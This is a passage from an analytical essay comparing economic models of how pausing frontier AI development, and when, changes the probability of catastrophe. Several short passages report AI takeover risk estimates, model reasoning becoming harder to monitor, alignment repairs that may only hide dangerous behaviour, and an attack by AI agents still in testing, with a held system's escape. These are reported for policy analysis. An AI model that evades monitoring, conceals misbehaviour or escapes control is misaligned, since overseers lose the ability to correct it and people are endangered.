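- w is the hazard of standing still, which is state hazard only: h(F)·e^(−S).

Adding a small amount m to safety knowledge reduces every later hazard by roughly the fraction m, so a month of learning removes about mA from the hazard ahead. Meanwhile the current system stays in use and adds w. The value of a month's pause is therefore

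v = mA − w,

measured in cumulative hazard saved.

At the start of the takeoff period, the whole danger is still ahead, so A is 1.386, the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 75 percent risk. The first system is fairly safe, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. At the usual safety effort,

v = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117.

Learning removes about fifty times as much hazard as waiting adds. An early pause would still help on this path even if safety research were much less productive than Gan assumes. Pausing lowers risk whenever m is larger than w/A, which is only 0.0017 at the start. If full-speed risk stayed at 75 percent, research that cut later hazard by 0.2 percent a month would be enough for an early pause to help.

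The formula for v treats the pause as very short. For a pause of d months, the exact reduction in cumulative hazard is

v·(1 − e^(−md))/m.

This grows more slowly than d, because knowledge gained early in the pause leaves less hazard for later knowledge to remove. A full month's pause at the start lowers H from 1.386 to 1.274 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent. The expression always has the same sign as v, so on this path the length of a pause doesn't affect whether it helps or harms.

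During the pause, the lab learns 2.16 times as fast if it moves its research compute to safety, and half as fast if it gives all its compute to customers. The rate only halves in the second case because Gan assumes that half of what a lab normally learns needs no dedicated compute and comes, for instance, from studying systems already in use. The probabilities below and the starting value for the customer-only pause are new calculations from Gan's formulas.

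| Use of compute during the pause | Value of a month at the start | Catastrophe probability after a one-month pause at the start | When pausing stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual safety effort | 0.117 | 72.0% | month 15.9 |
| Research compute moves to safety | 0.255 | 68.4% | month 16.7 |
| All compute serves customers | 0.057 | 73.6% | month 14.8 |

After the months listed in the last column, v is negative and a pause raises the probability of catastrophe, even though most of the danger is still ahead. Working through Gan's equations for month 15.9 gives an A of about 0.93, two thirds of its starting value. But the system that the lab would be holding in place has itself become dangerous. The hazard of standing still has risen roughly 35-fold, to 0.08 a month, and now equals the danger that a month of ordinary safety research can remove.

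By month 17, the same calculation gives an A of 0.66 and a w of 0.18, so at the usual safety effort

v = 0.0861 × 0.66 − 0.18 = −0.13 (using unrounded values).

A month's pause at that point raises the probability of catastrophe over the whole takeoff period from 75 to about 78 percent, an increase nearly as large as the reduction from a pause at the start.

Better use of compute can postpone the turning point only slightly. A lab that moves its research compute to safety learns more than four times as fast as one that only serves customers, but this extends the useful period of a pause by less than two months. By then, the hazard from the current system is rising too quickly for faster learning to keep up for long.

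These dates don't depend on the disputed 75 percent. If every hazard in the scenario were smaller by the same factor, A and w would shrink together and v would change sign in the same month. But pausing would also help less. With a full-speed risk of 10 percent and the same safety yield, a month's pause at the start would lower the risk to 9.2 percent, a drop of less than one percentage point instead of three.

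The split between state and step hazard has a larger effect on when a pause stops helping. If all the danger were state hazard, w would be twice as large, and a pause with the usual safety effort would stop helping at month 14.8 instead of 15.9. If it were all step hazard, standing still would be safe, and any pause that produced knowledge would help. Gan assumes an even split, but there is little evidence about which kind of danger would dominate.

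The dates also depend on the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If later systems remained dangerous, the knowledge gained during a pause would help protect people from them too. That would make A larger late in the takeoff period, so pausing could stay worthwhile for longer.

### When safety research achieves nothing

If safety research produces no knowledge, m is zero and v equals −w. Every pause on the same path as before then raises the risk. A month's pause at the start would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the 75 percent probability of catastrophe, while one at month 17 would add about four points.

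If danger accrues while everyone waits, a slowdown adds state hazard (the risk that builds up over time), as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model. It leaves the total step hazard (the risk from each advance) unchanged and brings no extra protection. In the no-learning version of this scenario, Gan rescales the hazards so that full speed still has a 75 percent risk, with state and step hazard each contributing 0.693, half the cumulative hazard.

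Gan first considers a constant cap on capability research, based on the AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. Gan lowers capability research's share of compute from 50 percent to 7.7 percent, which extends the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. With no learning, the cap raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80 percent. The cumulative state hazard rises from 0.693 to about 0.94.

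That increase is modest for a takeoff that lasts 12 months longer, because about 11 of the extra months, by Gan's formula for the dates, fall in the lower half of the capability range, when systems are still fairly safe. The lab's compute keeps growing under the cap, so by the dangerous final stage the lab is moving at nearly 80 percent of the speed it would have had at the same capability without the cap.

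The AI Futures Project also proposed letting companies use only older models for AI research, giving a nine-month lag as an example. Gan sets the lag at 21 months so that, like the cap, it delays development by up to a year. In Gan's model, this lag raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, to about 92 percent, and the cumulative state hazard reaches about 1.81.

The lag does more harm because it slows research most when capability has recently risen fastest. The old model is then much weaker than the newest one, so research loses much of the help AI could have given. This happens late in the takeoff period, and the lab spends its extra months with very dangerous systems.

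The AI Futures Project criticizes a constant compute cap for adding most of its delay at low capability. It argues that delay is worth more near the end of takeoff because smarter AIs can help with alignment. That argument depends on the AIs producing useful safety knowledge. If they don't, the end of takeoff is the worst time to add delay.

In the no-learning case, a pacing rule that only moves compute from customers to safety research reduces customer services without changing the risk. Capability research continues at full speed, so the rule adds no time at any capability level.

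The length of the takeoff period also affects the size of the harm. If takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, and Gan adjusts both rules to cause a year's delay again, the cap raises the probability of catastrophe by only 1.7 percentage points. The increase is small because compute has longer to grow, so the capped lab has regained almost all its speed by the time its systems are most dangerous. The lag still raises the probability by 14.5 points.

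A slowdown can raise the risk even when research is of some use. Gan again holds full-speed risk at 75 percent. If research produces one hundredth as much knowledge as in the main scenario, the cap in the 18-month case still raises the risk to 79.6 percent.

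## How fast does safety research progress during a delay?

In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start of the takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. That result depends on one number, the safety yield. The table below shows the results for different safety yields, with everything else held fixed, including the 75 percent risk at full speed. In each case, the lab pauses for twelve months while keeping its usual safety effort, then resumes its previous path. All rows except the fourth are new calculations from Gan's formula.

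| Safety yield | Cut in later hazard per month | Catastrophe probability after a year's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 75.7% |
| A quarter of Gan's value | 2.1% | 66.6% |
| Half of Gan's value | 4.2% | 57.2% |
| Gan's value | 8.3% | 40.0% |
| 1.5 times Gan's value | 12.1% | 26.5% |
| Twice Gan's value | 15.8% | 17.1% |

A one-year delay can lower the risk of catastrophe by 58 percentage points or raise it slightly, depending on the row, and we have no measurements to show which row is right. Modelers therefore have to decide what makes safety knowledge grow and guess how fast it does.

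### Time, effort or information

In Binder's and Bostrom's models, the launch risk falls by a fixed proportion every year, regardless of who does the research or how many chips they have. That is good enough for a planner who only picks a date, but it means the risk falls by the same proportion in a year when labs mostly serve customers as in a year when they put most of their compute into safety.

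Binder and Bostrom apply the proportional cut to the probability of catastrophe, while Gan applies it to the cumulative hazard. A monthly cut of 8.3 percent adds up to 64 percent over a year. That cut lowers a probability of 75 percent to 27 percent. If it is applied instead to the corresponding hazard of 1.386, the hazard falls to 0.493, which is a probability of 39 percent. Two modelers could therefore agree on the rate of safety progress and still differ by 12 percentage points. At low risks the difference nearly disappears, because probability and cumulative hazard are almost equal. On Bostrom's measure, which is the proportional cut in probability, a fall from 75 percent to 40 percent is a yearly cut of 47 percent, compared with 10 percent in Binder's example.

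Gan's safety knowledge is a stock that research effort builds:

growth of S per month = σ·y(s).

Here σ (sigma) is the safety yield at the usual effort, and y(s) is a multiplier that rises with s, the share of compute the lab gives to safety research. At the usual share of 5 percent, y(s) equals 1.

If safety research accumulates through effort, a lab can add to it without any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) uses the same model to study a lab that moves compute from serving customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period, and leaves capability research unchanged. Every system arrives on its original date, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent. Customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period. Effort alone may therefore provide some of the protection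 people hope to get from a delay, and an estimate of the delay's effect should exclude that part.

Other economists treat waiting as a source of information about harms. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that learns about a technology's risks as time passes and adopts it gradually. Joshua Gans concludes that learning by using the technology generally favors faster adoption instead. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by doing and by waiting. They find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when nobody knows how the learning works.

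Information about a system's dangers lowers risk only if people act on it, whereas safety knowledge in Gan's model lowers the hazard as soon as it exists. In a made-up example, a planned system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if launched, and a year of study would expose the danger in half of those cases. The risk falls to 10 percent if the developers abandon the system whenever they find the danger, but stays at 20 percent if competition makes them launch anyway. Gan's assumption is reasonable for a better training method, but less so for a worrying test result.

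If most information comes from use, halting all deployment would also stop most of the learning. In the pauses Gan models, the current system stays in service, so the lab keeps learning from it.

### Where the 8.3 percent comes from

The figure comes from a hypothetical example by the AI Futures Project, in which independent assessors estimate the risk each company poses and the government caps it. This lowers the risk from 75 percent at full speed to around 40 percent, while the United States stays ahead of China.

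Gan gets a monthly yield from this by replacing the regime with a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, safety research keeps its 5 percent of compute. The lab's total compute is held constant, so that it later continues on the same path from where it left off.

The pause has to bring H down from 1.386 to −ln(0.6), or 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent. It affects H in two ways. Twelve months of research multiply all the later hazard by e^(−12σ). Meanwhile the first system stays in use and produces state hazard, at 0.00235 a month to begin with and less as knowledge grows. The yield has to satisfy

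0.00235·(1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386·e^(−12σ) = 0.511.

The solution is σ = 0.0861, which cuts the later hazard by 8.3 percent a month. Over 12 months, this multiplies the hazard by e^(−12σ) = 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, which brings the total to the required 0.511.

The model can't be evidence that a year's pause lowers the risk from 75 percent to 40, because Gan chose the yield to produce that answer. We can still use the model to work out what else would follow if the judgment were right, such as how much a shorter or later pause would lower the risk. The previous section's result that a month's pause at the start lowers the risk to 72 percent rests on the same judgment, since that reduction is about a twelfth of the one assumed for a year.

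The estimated monthly cut is also sensitive to the AI Futures Project's judgment. If the project had written 60 percent instead of 40, the same equation would give a monthly cut of 3.6 percent, and with 20 percent it would give 14.5 percent. The project offered 40 percent only as an illustration, so there is little basis for ruling out either alternative.

I would be more worried about the translation from regime to pause, if only because it is easy to overlook.

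Unlike a pause, the project's regime lets companies advance when they have a strong safety case. It also rewards them for choosing safer but more expensive designs, monitoring their systems closely and withdrawing a model that misbehaves. Some of the fall in risk from 75 percent to 40 percent would come from those measures rather than from the extra months. If they accounted for half of the reduction, measured in halvings of hazard, a year's pause alone would lower the risk only to about 57 percent.

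The regime would probably also increase safety research. If the lab moved its capability compute to safety during the pause, and this made it learn 2.16 times as fast, it would reach 40 percent even if the usual effort yielded only 3.9 percent a month. Gan says the mapping is a modeling assumption.

### Twenty times the compute, less than three times the learning

The multiplier for safety effort is

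y(s) = ½ + ½·√(s/0.05).

The first term in y is fixed at 0.5 and represents learning that needs no dedicated compute. The second term is 0.5 when 5 percent of the lab's compute goes to safety, and it grows with the square root of that share. Raising the share to 100 percent gives safety research twenty times as much compute. The square root of 20 is about 4.47, so the second term rises to 2.24 and y to 2.74.

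Smaller increases look better in proportion. The AI Futures Project suggests reserving 25 percent of compute for safety research, which would speed up learning by 62 percent. A steady 20 percent would speed it up by half. (OpenAI's well-known pledge of 2023 was smaller than that. As Gan notes, it covered 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years.)

Both halves of the formula are guesses, but they affect whether delay is the right approach. If most safety progress needs no dedicated compute, extra time helps much more than extra chips. If progress depends mainly on compute, a lab can achieve much of it by buying more chips, without slowing down.

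Gan also assumes that learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. The lab's compute doubles every six months, but the lab learns no more from a 5 percent share in month 18 than in month 1. In an alternative version, the compute-dependent half of learning grows with the number of chips. The usual 5 percent share then produces knowledge 1.5 times as fast after a year as at the start, and 1.9 times as fast after 18 months.

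Safety research can also advance capability. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mix of the two, and assumes that devoting 25 percent of compute to safety would advance capability as much as devoting another 5 percent to capability research. Gan tests the same one-fifth ratio in one version of the model. Under that version's formula, a lab that moved all its capability research compute to safety would still advance at 46 percent of its full speed at the same date and capability level. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their safety research so that they gain no advantage by hiding capability work in it. It concedes that this could make the research less useful, because companies would keep their best code and algorithms out of it.

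Methods that work on today's systems may fail on stronger ones. Gan models this by making existing knowledge less applicable as capability rises. In one version, half of what the lab knows at the start of the takeoff period no longer applies by the end.

These assumptions change how much a year's pause lowers the risk when the lab moves its research compute to safety. In Gan's main version, the risk falls by 55 percentage points. It falls by 68 if learning grows with the number of chips, by 49 if a fifth of safety compute advances capability, and by 42 if half the knowledge fades. (Each pause starts at its best date, and the lab resumes with the compute it has gained in the meantime.) The level of the yield matters more than any of these assumptions. With a quarter of the fitted yield, the risk falls by only 21 points.

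### How slow is too slow?

Because a government would have to write its rules before it knew the yield, Gan asks how low the yield could be before two promises become impossible to keep. The first is to keep the hazard at or below 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival catch up.

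Before any protection, the last system of the takeoff period has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. To bring the hazard down to the ceiling, safety knowledge must reach ln 57, or about 4.05, which means halving the hazard 5.8 times. If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, safety knowledge grows by 0.0861 × 2.74 = 0.236 a month, so each halving takes 2.9 months and reaching the ceiling takes 17.2 months.

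The deadline allows 30 months: 18 for a full-speed takeoff plus 12 of delay. That is enough time at the fitted yield. But if the yield is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value, no policy can meet both requirements, however it arranges the pauses. The actual minimum is higher, because this calculation assumes that all compute goes to safety for 30 months, leaving none to build the systems.

Gan also describes a policy that works at 0.69 of the fitted yield. The lab does only safety research for the first year. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat its original development path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50. The rest goes to safety, and customers get nothing until month 30. The lab needs one more halving than in the calculation above, because it must also protect people from the step hazard of building each new system. Under this policy, the probability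 of catastrophe is 8 percent at 0.69 of the fitted yield and 2 percent at the full fitted yield. Gan's results don't settle whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted yield. If half the early knowledge fades, the policy works only if the yield is at least 7 percent above the fitted value.

If the hazard stayed at its ceiling of 0.0492 for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent. Total risk under the policy is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

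These thresholds assume that a lower yield leaves each system as dangerous as before, which raises the risk at full speed. At half the fitted yield, that risk is 93.5 percent. If we instead hold it at 75 percent by making the systems less dangerous, the minimum yield falls from 0.57 to about 0.45 of the fitted value. At that yield, a year's pause lowers the risk from 75 percent to 59. (Both figures are new calculations.) So someone who thinks a year's pause would lower the risk to 60 percent rather than 40 should conclude that this ceiling and this deadline are incompatible.

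### What experts think lead time achieves

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives another set of judgments. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. He describes five situations that differ in how much political will exists and how much lead time it provides for safety work:

- In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff.
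- In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years.
- In Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety.
- In Plan D, a small team inside the company works with limited compute and little support.
- In Plan E, almost nobody is trying.

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. He tentatively estimates about 45 percent for Plan D, which he considers close to the present situation.

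As cumulative hazards, these are 0.073 for Plan A, 0.598 for Plan D and 1.386 for Plan E. Moving from Plan D to Plan A cuts the hazard by a factor of about eight, or three halvings. Spread evenly over ten years, that is one halving every 3.3 years, compared with one every eight months at Gan's yield. Greenblatt may still expect fast research, because most of the gain could come in the first years and leave little danger to remove later. But Plan A also includes more effort and a more careful takeoff, so the ten-year delay may account for only part of the reduction.

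The step from Plan E to Plan D is more surprising because it cuts the hazard by 57 percent while relying on a few committed people in each company instead of a long delay. The AI Futures Project's regime, which Gan equates with a year's pause, cuts the hazard by 63 percent from the same starting point. If both judgments are right, the first serious effort reduces the hazard almost as much as a year's pause.

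That would also mean that the value of a delay depends on how people use it. The AI Futures Project likewise claims that a year would reduce the risk substantially, provided the United States uses it wisely. None of these numbers is an independent check on the others, because all are personal estimates and the AI Futures Project labels its scenarios with the same plan letters.

### Why alignment results don't give a yield

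Amodei thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with today's models than with those of a few years ago. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator can rely on.

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten target alignment failures. If AI systems can do such work, a month of delay could allow much more safety research than it used to. But OpenAI reported the same year that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. That would weaken an existing protection if developers rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behavior.

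Neither result measures hazard. To turn ten repaired failures into a yield, we would need to know how much of the total hazard came from such failures. Suppose the repairs work nine times out of ten. If these failures account for a tenth of a cumulative hazard of 1.386, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 72 percent, and if they account for half, it falls to 53 percent. The experiment would give the same result in both cases. We would also need to know whether the repairs still hold in stronger systems, and whether they remove the dangerous behavior or only make it harder to detect.

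The monitoring result has the same gap. In Gan's model, it would count as knowledge that fades as capability grows, but how much fades depends on how often monitoring would have prevented a catastrophe and what could replace it. Researchers can count repaired failures and missed warnings in a test, but they have no record of past irreversible catastrophes against which to calibrate those counts.

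## Is an early pause better than a late one?

Most of the calculations so far put the pause at the start of the takeoff period. A government that can pause only briefly might prefer to wait until AI systems are stronger. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States, acting alone, could halt for about a year before China caught up. If it used that year while systems were weaker, it would have no lead left for a pause when stronger ones arrived.

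People who favor a late pause expect researchers to learn more from stronger systems. Researchers could study dangerous behavior directly instead of guessing at it, and could use the systems as assistants. Their findings would also be more likely to hold for the most dangerous systems, because fewer generations of models would lie in between. The case for an early pause is that weak systems are safer to keep running during the research, and that early findings protect people for more of AI's development. Bostrom favors a late pause, and Gan mostly an early one.

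### A burst of learning at the end

In Bostrom's single-launch model, safety improves at a constant rate. His multiphase model splits the wait before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers are technically able to deploy AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he deliberately does not define precisely). Phase 2 is any further delay they choose before deploying it at scale.

During Phase 1, researchers have only precursors of the system to be launched, so Bostrom assumes that the launch risk falls by just 5 or 10 percent a year. In Phase 2, they can run the system itself in confined conditions, test it for failures and use it for safety research. He expects rapid progress at first, then slower progress as the easier problems are solved. The last column below applies his rates to a system whose launch risk is 20 percent at the start of Phase 2.

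| Stage of Phase 2 | Length | Yearly cut in launch risk | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | 8.1% |
| 2d | no limit | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

The first 3.6 months cut the risk by 30 percent. At a Phase 1 rate of 5 percent a year, the same cut would take seven years.

The planner again maximizes the expected life of people now alive, this time with a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good after a successful launch and a mild aversion to gambling. These are some of the best pauses Bostrom reports, counted from the start of Phase 2, when safety improves by 5 percent a year in both Phase 1 and stage 2c:

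| Years until AGI | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in this table, and the longest pause is 6.3 years. These are the times at which stages 2a, 2b and 2c end. Safety progress drops abruptly at the end of each stage, so the planner tends to end the pause then. The recommended lengths are therefore close to being assumptions. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect a burst of safety progress, but he has no measurement of its size or duration.

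A late pause also gives developers time to find out how dangerous their system is. In another version of the model, the planner initially considers risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent equally likely, and tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20 percent risk fails a test 20 percent of the time. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average launch risk from 20.2 to 17.3 percent.

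Testing doesn't always lower the risk. If AGI is available now and stage 2c brings 10 percent a year, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average launch risk from 15.4 percent to 16.9 percent, because the planner launches sooner when test results are good.

### Does hurrying to the pause make anyone safer?

Bostrom recommends reaching AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." When his model also allows the wait for AGI (Phase 1) to be shortened, the best choice is often to skip it entirely. For example, if AGI is five years away, the risk today is 50 percent and safety improves by 5 percent a year in the meantime, the best choice in the model is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch.

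Bostrom's formula then gives a launch risk of 26 percent, compared with 20 percent if Phase 1 had run its full five years before the same pause. With AGI twenty years away, the hurried launch still carries a 26 percent risk, compared with 10 percent for the normal Phase 1 followed by its best pause of 11 months.

So following the first half of the slogan makes an AI catastrophe more likely in Bostrom's own model. He recommends it because of the deaths and the discounting that he counts against waiting. Only the second half is meant to make AI safer. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 very much, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

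### The danger of a system held back

The multiphase model also treats the finished system as harmless until launch. Bostrom does consider that the world might become more dangerous once AGI is near, for instance because specialized AI spreads the ability to make bioweapons. He models this by doubling ordinary mortality during Phase 2, which shortens the best pause from 9.4 months to 3.6 when AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20 percent.

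That doubling adds about 0.2 percent a month, and it doesn't include the chance that the held system itself escapes. The July attack, by OpenAI agents still being tested, suggests that this omission is serious.

Binder's model can show how the omission affects the probability of catastrophe if its background hazard is used to represent the danger from the waiting system. The system in the first table has a 20 percent launch risk. If it also carries a hazard of 1 percent a month while it waits, which the AI Futures Project uses as an example of a cap for one company, a pause of 3.6 months lowers the total risk from 20 percent to 17 percent. A pause of 1.3 years raises it to 23 percent. If the waiting system were harmless, the longer pause would cut the risk to 10.5 percent.

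If the burst of learning is as fast as Bostrom assumes, a short late pause is still worthwhile when waiting is moderately dangerous, but extending the pause beyond the burst is not.

### The same twelve months at different dates

A late pause has another disadvantage in Gan's scenario. The danger builds up before the most capable system is finished, so some of the harm a pause could have prevented may already have happened.

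Gan compares single pauses of twelve months. During the pause, the lab moves its research compute to safety and learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. Afterwards it repeats its original path at the original pace, using only as much research compute as it would have used without the pause. Every later system arrives exactly a year late. In the main version, the safety yield is constant and everything the lab learns carries over to later systems. The best start is then month 0, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 60.2 percentage points, from 75 percent to about 15. (The 55-point fall mentioned earlier was for a lab that resumes with all the compute it has gained.)

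The other rows of this table are new calculations from Gan's formulas.

| Start of a twelve-month pause | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | 15% |
| Month 6 | 19% |
| Month 12 | 31% |
| Month 15 | 50% |
| Month 17 | 81% |
| No pause | 75% |

Delaying the pause by six months adds little risk, because capability has barely increased by then. Compared with an immediate pause, waiting until month 12 raises the cumulative hazard, H, from 0.16 to 0.37, which roughly doubles the risk. About two thirds of the increase arises because the first year of development now happens without the extra protection. The rest comes from exposure to a more dangerous system during the pause.

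Faster learning could make up for some of this, but not all of it if the pause starts after month 12. By then the lab has accumulated a hazard of about 0.16, as much as the whole path carries after an immediate pause. A later pause would therefore be worse than an immediate one even if researchers removed every remaining danger on its first day. At month 17, such a pause would still leave a 52 percent risk.

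Bostrom's planner faces no such limit, because in his model nothing can go wrong before launch. The two models differ in how fast people learn from strong systems and in when the danger occurs. Gan assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, while Bostrom assumes that it begins with deployment. Gan finds that a late delay can be worthwhile if some danger continues after the takeoff period, or if safety research becomes more productive as capability or compute grows.

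### When early knowledge goes out of date

When safety knowledge, S, fades as capability, F, rises, Gan's equation for it gains a second term:

growth of S per month = σ(F)·y(s) − d·speed·S.

The first term is learning, as before, except that the yield σ may now depend on capability. The second term is the loss of knowledge as capability grows. After capability rises by ΔF, a fraction e^(−d·ΔF) of what the lab knew still applies. With d = 0.693, half of what the lab knew at the start of the takeoff period still applies at the end. Knowledge doesn't fade during a pause, because the loss depends on how much capability changes, not on how much time passes.

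Losing half the knowledge from an early pause more than halves the factor by which the pause reduces hazard. A twelve-month pause at the start adds 2.23 to S, which divides the hazard of later systems by about nine. If only half of that increase still applies to the last system, it divides that system's hazard by about three.

Moving the pause from an early date to a later one lowers the total risk if

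extra protection after the later date > protection lost between the two dates + extra hazard during the pause.

Gan tests this with and without the loss of knowledge, and with a safety yield that either stays constant or triples by the end of the takeoff period. The risk at full speed is 75 percent in every row.

| Yield at the end | Knowledge that carries over | Best start | Fall in risk, immediate start | Fall in risk, best start |
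|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | all | month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | all | month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | half | month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | half | month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripling the yield leaves the best start at month 0 because the yield rises with capability, which rises slowly for most of the takeoff period. By month 12 the lab has covered only 29 percent of the capability range, and its research is about 1.4 times as productive as at the start. When the yield has nearly tripled, most of the danger has passed or is about to arrive.

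Loss of knowledge alone moves the best start to month 2.1, which improves the result by a negligible 0.03 points. The two effects are stronger together because they multiply. At month 9.2, a month of research leaves the last system with about 39 percent more protection than a month at the start would. This justifies waiting, but the extra gain from waiting is only 3.1 points, compared with the 44.8 the lab gets by pausing immediately.

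I find the small size of that gain more informative than the date. In the last row, a pause at month 13.5 still lowers the risk by 43.2 points, so starting early rather than fairly late makes little difference there, though it makes a large difference in the main version. Someone unsure whether knowledge carries over could therefore lose a few points of risk reduction by pausing too early, but many more by pausing too late.

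A much larger jump in productivity could change this. In Bostrom's model, the burst is equivalent to research becoming 11 or 23 times as fast as in Phase 1, depending on the scenario. In Gan's, research speeds up gradually to three times its starting rate. None of these figures comes from data. A burst that came only with the finished system would be too late to help in Gan's scenario, because the dangerous part would already be over.

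Gan also looks at rules other than these repeated-path pauses, across ten versions of the safety technology. Pausing near the start and moving compute to safety lowers the risk in every version, by 21 to 68 points. Restricting AI research to older models, which puts most of the delay late, lowers the risk by as much as 36 points in some versions and raises it by as much as 12 in others.

### A monthly cap can rule out both ends

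A government might want to limit the danger in each month as well as the total. Gan's cap on monthly hazard adds three requirements to a twelve-month pause. The lab must not exceed the cap before the pause begins, the system it keeps during the pause must stay under the cap, and the lab must learn enough to keep every later system under it.

Early pauses tend to fail the last requirement and late ones the first. Gan applies the test to the case in the bottom row of the table, where the yield triples and half the knowledge fades:

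- At a cap of 0.50 a month, every start before month 17.2 passes.
- At 0.30, starts from month 8.5 pass, and the best date of month 9.2 is among them.
- At 0.15, only starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 pass.
- At 0.0492, the cap used earlier, no start passes.

With the cap at 0.15, a lab that pauses before month 13.5 learns too slowly, and loses too much of what it learns, to protect people from the final systems. A lab that pauses after month 15.8 has already exceeded the cap. The best remaining date is month 13.5. The cap therefore lowers the risk in the worst month but raises the total risk over the takeoff period from 27 percent, with a pause at month 9.2, to about 32 percent.

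None of these caps is strict by ordinary standards. A hazard of 0.15 sustained for a month means a 14 percent chance of catastrophe. The lab would need 35.5 months of learning to meet the 0.0492 cap with an immediate pause, and more than 17 months even with a constant yield and no loss of knowledge. The policy from the previous section could meet that cap with a delay of a year or less because the lab kept most of its compute on safety after development resumed, which these pauses don't allow.

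### Where Plan A puts its delay

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario built around a recommendation called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This delay comes before anyone has built superintelligence, whereas Bostrom would have developers reach the capability first and then delay deployment.

Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research while the industry builds safeguards for later development. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, meant to allow time to solve alignment, spread the benefits of AI and keep a few people from acquiring unprecedented power. The last two aims are a reason to delay before superintelligence exists, since whoever held it would already have great power.

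The start date also matters less if the pause lasts a decade. A country that can pause for only one year has to choose between studying weak systems and studying strong ones, but in ten years researchers could do a good deal of both, provided that both governments can verify the agreement.

The AI Futures Project is confident that the United States, if acting alone, should start aggressive pacing at roughly the point where AI fully automates software engineering, which is month 0 in Gan's scenario. Its members' median forecasts for that point run from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting now would clearly help, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good. The project also thinks slowing down matters most late in the takeoff period, which is compatible with starting early because a government can slow development further as the danger grows.

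Pacing before then would lengthen the run-up more than the takeoff itself, so its value depends on which period is more dangerous. There are also political arguments on both sides. Bostrom worries that people would see an early pause as pointless and refuse a later one when it mattered. The AI Futures Project replies, in effect, that a government planning to wait may change its mind, or recognize the milestone only after development has passed more dangerous ones. It also expects early practice to make later pacing more competent.

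In Gan's scenario, the formulas above imply that a twelve-month pause starting at month 14 lowers the probability of catastrophe to 42 percent. If officials spend three more months debating whether to start, the same pause begins at month 17 and raises the probability to 81 percent.

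## Can a pause make the restart more dangerous?

In the twelve-month pauses compared above, the lab then resumes its original path at its original speed. A real lab would probably finish a year's pause with more chips and better methods than it had at the start, and it would want to use them. Development could then be faster after the pause than before it, and perhaps more dangerous.

### What accumulates during a pause

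A compute overhang consists of chips that accumulate during a pause and could speed up development afterwards. An algorithmic overhang consists of better training methods that researchers find during the pause but can't yet use at the frontier. The size of each depends on what the pause forbids.

A ban on large training runs lets companies keep accumulating chips and improving algorithms. They can buy chips to serve customers and switch them to training the day the ban ends, while their researchers test new methods on small models. A ban on all capability research would stop most algorithmic progress at companies that obeyed it, but chips would still accumulate. A cap on chips limits the compute overhang but leaves researchers free to get more out of the chips they have. Chipmakers could also keep improving their designs under a cap, then build the new chips in large numbers once it ended.

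The simplest proposal from the AI Futures Project would rule out frontier training by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Even under this strict rule, the project expects that companies might generate training data early and save it for later, and that human engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

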